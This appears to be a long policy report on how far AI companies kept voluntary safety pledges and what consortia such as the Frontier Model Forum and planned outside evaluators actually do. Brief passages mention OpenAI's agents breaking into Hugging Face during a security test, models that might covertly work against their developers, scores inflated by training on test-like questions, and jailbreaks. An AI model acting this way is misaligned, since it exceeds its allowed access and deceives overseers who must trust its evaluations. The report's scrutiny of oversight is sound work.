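Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, which a company can do without explaining how it detects them. They want future pledges to require disclosures that outsiders can verify, and suggest that six months after signing, each signatory publish a report on what it has done about each commitment.

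In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, asked some companies for a statement on their progress. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that security was a priority across the company and that it always encrypted customers' data, but that data is separate from model weights. Google replied that it kept its models within its own infrastructure, where central security teams helped to protect them. In their answers on security, neither company indicated how many people could reach the weights or whether it watched for theft by staff, and neither claimed to be withholding these details for security reasons.

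### Early signatories and late ones

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which scored 13.3%, signed in July 2024, only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Time is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects differences between the companies that existed before they signed, rather than an effect of signing.

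The study also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This comparison largely overlaps with the one between early and later signatories, because all six members were among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that joined in September, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Inflection is an unusual case, though, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

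The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members are some of the largest AI developers, with more staff to write policies and more models to report on. Membership also raised their scores directly, because companies earned credit on one indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by other researchers, asks different questions and ranks the companies differently. It covers training data, computing power and how people use a model after release, among other things. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM got 95 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle of the ranking. All five had finished ahead of IBM in the study of the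 White House commitments.

### The elections accord, where companies reported on themselves

In February 2024, technology companies at the Munich Security Conference signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, such as faked recordings of candidates. Twenty signed at first, according to CyberScoop, and the number later reached 27. Their eight commitments included detecting such content, educating the public and being open about their own policies.

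The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews what the accord's signatories reported in the year after signing. They had three opportunities to report: Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024; they could publish updates on the accord's website in September; and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December.

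About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted an update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. A senator can summon executives to a hearing, which may explain why he got more replies. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments, or about five of the eight.

The reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. They accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so a rating could depend on how much a company chose to write. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the method and includes an example. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the reviewers rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its reply to Warner,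 Google described a €25 million investment and other specific measures, and they rated the same commitment as met.

About two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report. Some of those companies may have done a good deal to protect elections, but they had also promised to be transparent with the public, and not reporting is fair evidence that they broke that promise.

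The accord may also have required little that was new. Soon after the signing, the Brennan Center noted that many of the accord's pledges matched or resembled ones that half of the companies had made to the Biden administration the previous summer. A company that had already promised to work on watermarks could report the same work under both pledges.

### How many companies met the Seoul deadline

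The main promise made at Seoul, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check, because a company either has published one or hasn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from soon after the deadline, lists eleven companies with published frameworks. One of them, Magic, had joined the pledge after Seoul, so ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft.

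Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, had published nothing that METR counted.

By December 2025 the pledge had twenty signatories, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve with a framework. The only company added to that group since February was Nvidia, which had also joined after Seoul, so the six original signatories that were late in February still had no framework ten months later. Since the pledge carried no penalty, they had little to lose except some reputation.

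The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard and found that most of the sixteen signatories had failed to meet at least one part of the Seoul promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published a document. The number of companies that published a document is therefore an upper limit on the number that kept the whole promise.

### Grading the frameworks

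Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The signatories agreed at Seoul to define when a risk would be intolerable, but every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that writes this can skip those steps and still be following its framework.

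The frameworks were also weak on who would check each company's decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in any detail a post resembling a chief risk officer, an executive who watches for dangers.

Stelling and colleagues graded strictly. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear engineers, by comparison, have had decades to learn what a risk assessment should contain. The Seoul promise was also much less detailed than the 65 criteria, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promise.

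But the companies also fell well short of one another's best practices. A company that adopted the strongest measure any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those measures already appears in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that no company could yet commit to them.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written. A company might ignore an excellent framework, or take precautions it never wrote down. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions, so a grade applies only to the version they read.

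### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Unlike the other studies, the index isn't tied to one pledge. The latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

Staff collected public documents and invited the companies to answer a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. In the numerical scores below, a B is worth 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

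| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F |
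| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F |

The existential safety grade measures whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+.

The experts could use judgement that Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no scoring didn't allow, such as marking down a company whose tests existed but were poor. But outsiders can't reconstruct a grade or tell whether one severe examiner lowered it. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after the previous winter's edition, and xAI from a D to an F, but changes between editions are hard to interpret because the institute doesn't keep the list of indicators fixed. An edition that Stelling and colleagues describe had only 33.

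Like the other scorers, the Future of Life Institute relies heavily on what companies disclose, which may lower the scores of Chinese firms in particular. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need for voluntary rules because China already regulates advanced AI.

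### Would the companies have done it anyway?

None of these scores shows how much a company changed because it signed. For the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. A company could therefore earn a point for a practice it had adopted that spring. They recommend that signatories report what they changed because of a pledge, but nobody seems to have scored the same companies before and after they signed.

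No one appears to have applied the 30 indicators to companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Such a comparison would be better than none, though it would include far fewer outsiders than the studies of Responsible Care did.

Exame reports that companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models tend to score slightly higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This comparison is rough, because the code helps companies comply with a binding law and so isn't a purely voluntary pledge, and because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

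In the AI Safety Index, the seven companies that signed at Seoul average 1.45, and the two that didn't average 0.67. The gap may not be an effect of the pledge, because both non-signatories are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute has warned that its method may not suit Chinese companies. It is fairer to compare them with Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory among the nine. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign, scored 0.87. According to the institute, neither had published a safety framework by June 2026. Signing seems to have made no difference between these two. Even this comparison is imperfect, since DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have made similar promises in China.

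The dates of the Seoul frameworks are the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework before the Seoul summit, and seven of them published one by the deadline, some at the last moment. Meta published its framework a week before the summit in France, and Amazon and xAI published theirs on the day it opened.

The pledge probably caused several of the seven companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. Some might have written one anyway, because independent experts were already drafting the European Union's code of practice, which would ask for one. But the relevant European rules didn't apply until August 2025, so those rules alone gave companies little reason to hurry in February. Later revisions are harder to credit to the pledge. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller versions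 in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

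## What the standing consortia fund, share and test together

The Seoul pledge probably prompted several companies to publish a safety framework, but after the deadline nobody was responsible for following up with the companies that hadn't. A consortium has staff who could do this. They can also commission research that no single company would pay for, and pass one company's warning to the others on the day it arrives. How much of this they do depends on how much money and information the members give the consortium.

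The Frontier Model Forum is the consortium most directly linked to frontier development. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director, lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member, although it signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord.

### What membership requires and costs

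The conditions on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page would exclude a company with no safety process. An applicant must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, support outside research, and show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company whose reviews have never delayed a deployment can still meet the last condition, because it only has to show that they could. The published conditions don't provide for later inspections or list grounds for expulsion.

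Members must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, records $2 million in membership dues and $1.03 million in spending. It spent $202,278 on lawyers, about a fifth of the total, and $165,105 on advertising. The executive director started in October 2023 and was the only employee until March 2024. The Forum's revenue rose to $3 million the following year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

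These totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company. The four founders would have paid a total of $2 million in the first year, and six members would have paid $3 million in the second, after Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum hasn't confirmed this fee, but the estimate is useful for comparing dues with members' earnings.

Amazon's revenue in 2024 was about $638 billion, Alphabet's $350 billion and Meta's $165 billion, and Microsoft's was $282 billion in the year to June 2025. The total is $1,435 billion, or about $2.7 million a minute, so the four companies take in the Forum's annual revenue in 66 seconds. OpenAI is a fairer comparison, because much of Amazon's revenue comes from selling groceries and other goods. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, so a fee of $500,000 would be 0.0135% of that, or roughly 71 minutes of sales.

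The dues total doesn't include the time that members' staff spend on the Forum's working groups, which could be worth more than the dues. Even so, $3 million a year can't pay for much checking. The nuclear industry's institute employs several hundred people and sends teams into members' plants, whereas the Forum's published activities don't include inspections.

The members also control the Forum. Each voting member appoints one director, and all six directors in the annual report work for member companies, mostly in policy or public affairs. An older description, the Forum's *Our mission*, said an advisory board of people from universities, charities and elsewhere would inform its work, but the annual report lists no such board. If the Forum's staff concluded that a member had been careless, they would have to report it to a board on which that member has a seat.

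### The AI Safety Fund

More money has gone to outside researchers than to the Forum itself. The four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, and it has about $12 million. The philanthropic donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum doesn't report how much each contributor gave, so the companies' share is unknown.

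The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, or about $333,000 and $473,000 per recipient. It chose the second group from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That group includes Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and SecureBio, which studies whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

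Companies have already used one earlier project, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in their own testing. It contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Anthropic used the test when it evaluated Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The fund may therefore have helped a developer learn something about a model before releasing it, though a better test doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

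The grants required little access from the companies. In the first round, the fund supported only research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Grantees could find faults after a release but could not hold a release back. In the second round, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024 but did not award the money until November 2025.

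### Common terms for describing danger

Much of the Forum's other work is agreeing on definitions and methods. Its staff and experts from its members have written technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting risk thresholds, reducing risks and using outside assessors. They have also written shorter briefs, including six in the first seven months of 2026. A brief from March 2025 sorts biological safety test results into those a company should publish, show only to trusted experts or keep private.

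A more ambitious example is the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Its four scores measure how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Suppose one jailbreak takes an expert a week to devise and yields only a general description of an attack, while another is a paragraph that a beginner can paste into any chat to get working attack code. Without a common scale, a company might call both "serious" and spend its time on whichever arrived first.

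The Forum says it will test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is worth checking, since the two researchers who scored each company's White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. But even a reliable rating wouldn't commit a member to fixing the worst jailbreaks by any date. The framework could still improve decisions in companies that already want to fix their most dangerous flaws.

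### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about dangers specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information, to be shared only among members. The table adds likely reasons for sharing or withholding each kind, which are inferred from the companies' commercial position and don't come from the Forum.

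| Kind of information | Example | Reason to share | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Others may return the favour | A rival learns of an embarrassing flaw |
| Threats | Signs that a group is trying to steal model weights | The same group may attack every member | The company may have to admit that a theft succeeded |
| Capabilities of concern | A model that can plan a cyberattack without help | Others can prepare for similar models | A rival learns how advanced the model is |

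Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds an alarming ability in an unreleased model can keep quiet about it without breaking the sharing agreement. This limits how much the channel can support an agreement to slow down, because a company that was racing ahead would least want to discuss its unreleased models.

The agreement still removes some obstacles. Competitors who exchange technical information risk breaking competition law, and a company's lawyers might well tell a researcher not to warn a rival. The Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers to determine what members could share and what legal protections they needed. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped researchers at other companies learn about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

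The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had supported efforts to make their models safer. It had also used shared material to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have legitimate or harmful purposes. But the update doesn't count the reports shared, name a company that fixed a flaw or describe a release that changed. The claim is plausible, because a security team that receives a list of working jailbreaks will probably try them on its own models, but outsiders can't tell how often this has happened.

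Governments are not part of the agreement, although the Forum's founding mandate included sharing with them. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes briefings to governments as voluntary too, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law. The Forum also planned to extend sharing to other frontier developers, which would help because a jailbreak that works on members' models may also work on those of non-members such as xAI or Mistral.

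### Sharing information about copied models

The best-known reported use of the Forum's channel, against adversarial distillation, protects members' business as well as public safety. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, usually a smaller model on a stronger one's. A developer may do this with its own models to make a cheaper version. Distillation is adversarial when a rival collects huge numbers of answers from a model in breach of its terms of service and trains a competing model on them.

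Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. This could help because a copier who spreads requests over hundreds of accounts at three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, but the companies may notice the pattern if they compare records.

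The Forum's public documents are consistent with the report but don't confirm it. Six weeks earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had described copying as a danger to public safety, because a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole made the same argument to Congress in June and added that criminals can use a copied model freely once somebody releases it openly. He asked specifically for legal guidance on distillation, which suggests members wanted to share more about it than their lawyers were comfortable with.

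The safety argument against copying models is reasonable. If a developer spends months teaching a model to refuse requests for help with malware, a copy that doesn't refuse undoes much of that work. But companies would want to prevent copying even if the copies were harmless. American officials estimate that copying costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars in revenue a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

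This use of the channel is therefore good evidence that rivals can exchange sensitive information when they all benefit, but not that the Forum makes them do anything against their interests. It may still help later with warnings that benefit them less, because staff at competing companies now know whom to call and have their lawyers' permission.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

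In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, both Forum members, each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. In August they published the results in parallel posts, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. This was the most revealing exchange between two members that year, but it seems to have happened without the Forum, whose annual report for the period doesn't list it among its achievements.

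OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale, and each company accessed the other's models through the interface that paying developers use. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions, but neither handed over model weights or gave the other's researchers an unreleased model.

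Both companies found faults that would matter to customers. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also judged its competitor's o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

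The companies acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Each knew its own models better and had built its tests around how those models behave, so a rival's model might fail because the test suited it badly. The exercise also couldn't delay a release, since all the models were already out. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, which it released between the testing and the publication, had improved on several of the problems. But OpenAI had its own reasons to work on them, and it has not publicly attributed the improvements to Anthropic's results.

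Still, the exercise went further than the information-sharing agreement in one respect, because each company let a competitor look for faults and publish what it found. A careless developer would have more to fear from this than a careful one, so agreeing to it is better evidence of care than paying dues is. The added risk was modest, though, because any customer could already have run many of the same tests.

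The arrangement also depended on goodwill that could disappear quickly. On 1 August 2025, before the results came out, WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and their posts set no date for another round. A consortium could make such testing routine by setting a yearly date and choosing the tests in advance. Neither company could then withdraw unnoticed if it expected a bad result.

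### Consortia with a wider membership

The Partnership on AI brought charities and universities into the same organisation as the big technology companies, but membership gave critics little power. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, writing that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and an organisation that needs campaigners and the companies they criticise to agree is unlikely to endorse a ban.

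Many other charities stayed, so one resignation doesn't prove that the Partnership was useless. It later created a framework for synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, and the framework's supporters publish case studies of how they apply it. Outsiders can use these to see how a company handled a particular problem, but they can't see the Forum's confidential exchanges. The Partnership can be more open because it works mostly with information that companies are willing to publish, while the Forum's members can share a jailbreak that would be dangerous to make public.

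The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 organisations, instead promotes openly available AI models and tools. Its safety work includes tests that anyone can use. Its members tend to benefit from open models already because they buy them, study them or make the chips that run them. The Alliance may make those models safer, but it was not designed to restrain frontier developers. Meta belongs to both the Alliance and the Forum, and can do so easily because neither requires a member to give up what it gains from the other.

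### The plan for a Standards Authority

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release, which the existing consortia don't do. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American organisation to do this testing. Hassabis wanted funding that would be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times, to pay for skilled staff and the computing power for large-scale testing. The Forum's $3 million a year would cover little of this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spends tens of millions of pounds a year.

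Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first hoped for federal oversight. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and 李 attributes the trouble to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A working group then continued without the government. By late September it had discussed candidates for the leading posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included METR founder Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

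According to 李, the Authority would set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also work out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. This second role has received little attention but could be important. If the Authority specified what a risk threshold must measure, developers would find it harder to evade their Seoul promises by choosing lenient thresholds. Accrediting auditors could similarly make the White House accord harder to evade, since it lets a signatory hire anyone it considers independent.

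Neither improvement would mean much if companies could ignore the Authority, and the September reports don't describe any penalty for doing so. The working group also hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The government's centre already tests some, but some of the group thought the centre lacked the resources for the growing workload. An Authority that ran its own tests would know when a developer was about to release a dangerous model, rather than depending on developers and their auditors to tell it, as it would if it only wrote standards.

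Membership was also unsettled. According to 李, the planners didn't expect Meta or most developers of open models to join the first round of evaluations, though the standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, which gives three leading developers a large say over the threshold. If they set it too high, a rival can release a dangerous model without testing it, and if they set it too low, smaller companies may have to pay for evaluations they don't need. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the large American companies of forming a cartel.

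The person with experience of the Forum had some reason to doubt that new bodies solve much. The Forum's mandate already covers best practices, standards and information-sharing, yet three of its founders now want another organisation for closely related work. They may need a body with stronger powers than all six members would accept, or they may find it easier to announce a new institution than to strengthen an old one. The Authority's first rules should help show which explanation is better, because a body with real powers would need access to unreleased models and a penalty for members that refuse it.

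### What a changed decision would look like

A consortium has an effect when a member makes a different decision because of it. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a prompt makes its models explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and tells the other members through the Forum. Google tries the prompt on a model due for release that week, finds the same flaw and postpones the release by ten days to fix it. A fix without a delay would also count as an effect, as long as Google wouldn't have found the flaw on its own.

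Outsiders would need to know the planned release date, when the warning arrived and what Google did next. The Forum can't publish the paragraph, and Google might not want customers to know how close it came to releasing a flawed model. But the Forum could publish totals without naming anyone: how many warnings members sent in a year, how many recipients found the flaw in their own models, how long they took to fix it and how many releases they delayed. An external evaluator with access to the records could check those numbers.

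In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Other developers were running similar agents and could have used an early warning to tighten their own test environments. A record of when OpenAI told the Forum's other members, and of any tests they stopped as a result, would reveal more about the information-sharing agreement than its three categories do. The equivalent for the Standards Authority would be a release that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic postponed because the Authority's standards required more testing.

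## Letting outside evaluators in: one promise, two companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves what to tell one another. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside specialist who works inside a company for weeks or months and looks for problems the company has missed or would rather not mention. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly identical promises to admit such evaluators, but they carried them out differently, which makes the two companies useful to compare.

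In his essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators. He said that month that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

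Employee-like access is a lot to promise. Suppose a model's safety scores jump shortly before its release. An outside tester sees only the better scores, but an employee can ask an engineer what changed, and may learn that someone trained the model on questions much like the ones in the test. Letting outside evaluators have such conversations is a credible signal of good intentions, because a careless company would be reluctant to allow them.

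### What evaluators could already see

The promise is a burden only where it goes beyond the access that companies had already given, and they had given quite a lot. METR's *Featured Research* lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, as well as an exercise in which METR attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample and wording made it weak evidence. Anthropic had therefore given a critic access, and tolerated the published criticism, months before it promised to.

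Other companies had also given outside evaluators access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the reasoning those models wrote out before answering, and review non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. The terms were lenient toward the companies. They could approve which non-public evidence appeared, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions a "silent exit option", apparently a way for a company to withdraw without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies had influenced how it designed the exercise.

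OpenAI went further that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. On site, they had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

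Both companies had already let outside evaluators in before September. The promises' main additions concerned how freely evaluators could work inside the companies and who would decide what the evaluators published.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

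Most evaluators will get less than this, because Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
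- In the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second. METR is the only evaluator that NDTV places here.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on terms that were still more limited in October, and it had begun talks with Hugging Face. The promise of publication "without editorial control" therefore doesn't yet cover every evaluator. Anthropic says new evaluators first need to learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. That is reasonable for a firm that has never handled such secrets, but the firm must then get through a period in which Anthropic can block its reports before it is free to publish a harsh one.

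METR published two sets of findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released. An outsider relying on published results would have missed the additional speed-up.

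The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more awkward for the company. The evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These reports are evidence that Anthropic will let METR publicly disagree with it on a substantive matter. They are weaker evidence about the September promise, because METR had started this assessment on 12 August. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the promised programme.

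### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI's relations with evaluators became strained before it announced any terms. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

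Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

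OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Neither account comes with documents that would let an outsider decide between them. But even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, its remaining staff had reason to be more careful about what they told an evaluator.

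Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It didn't cut METR off. On 16 November, in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
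- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is also due to assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed available, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, but its position is quite different.

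| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models that might secretly work against their developer |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must be involved before a substantive talk with staff it hasn't approved |
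| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

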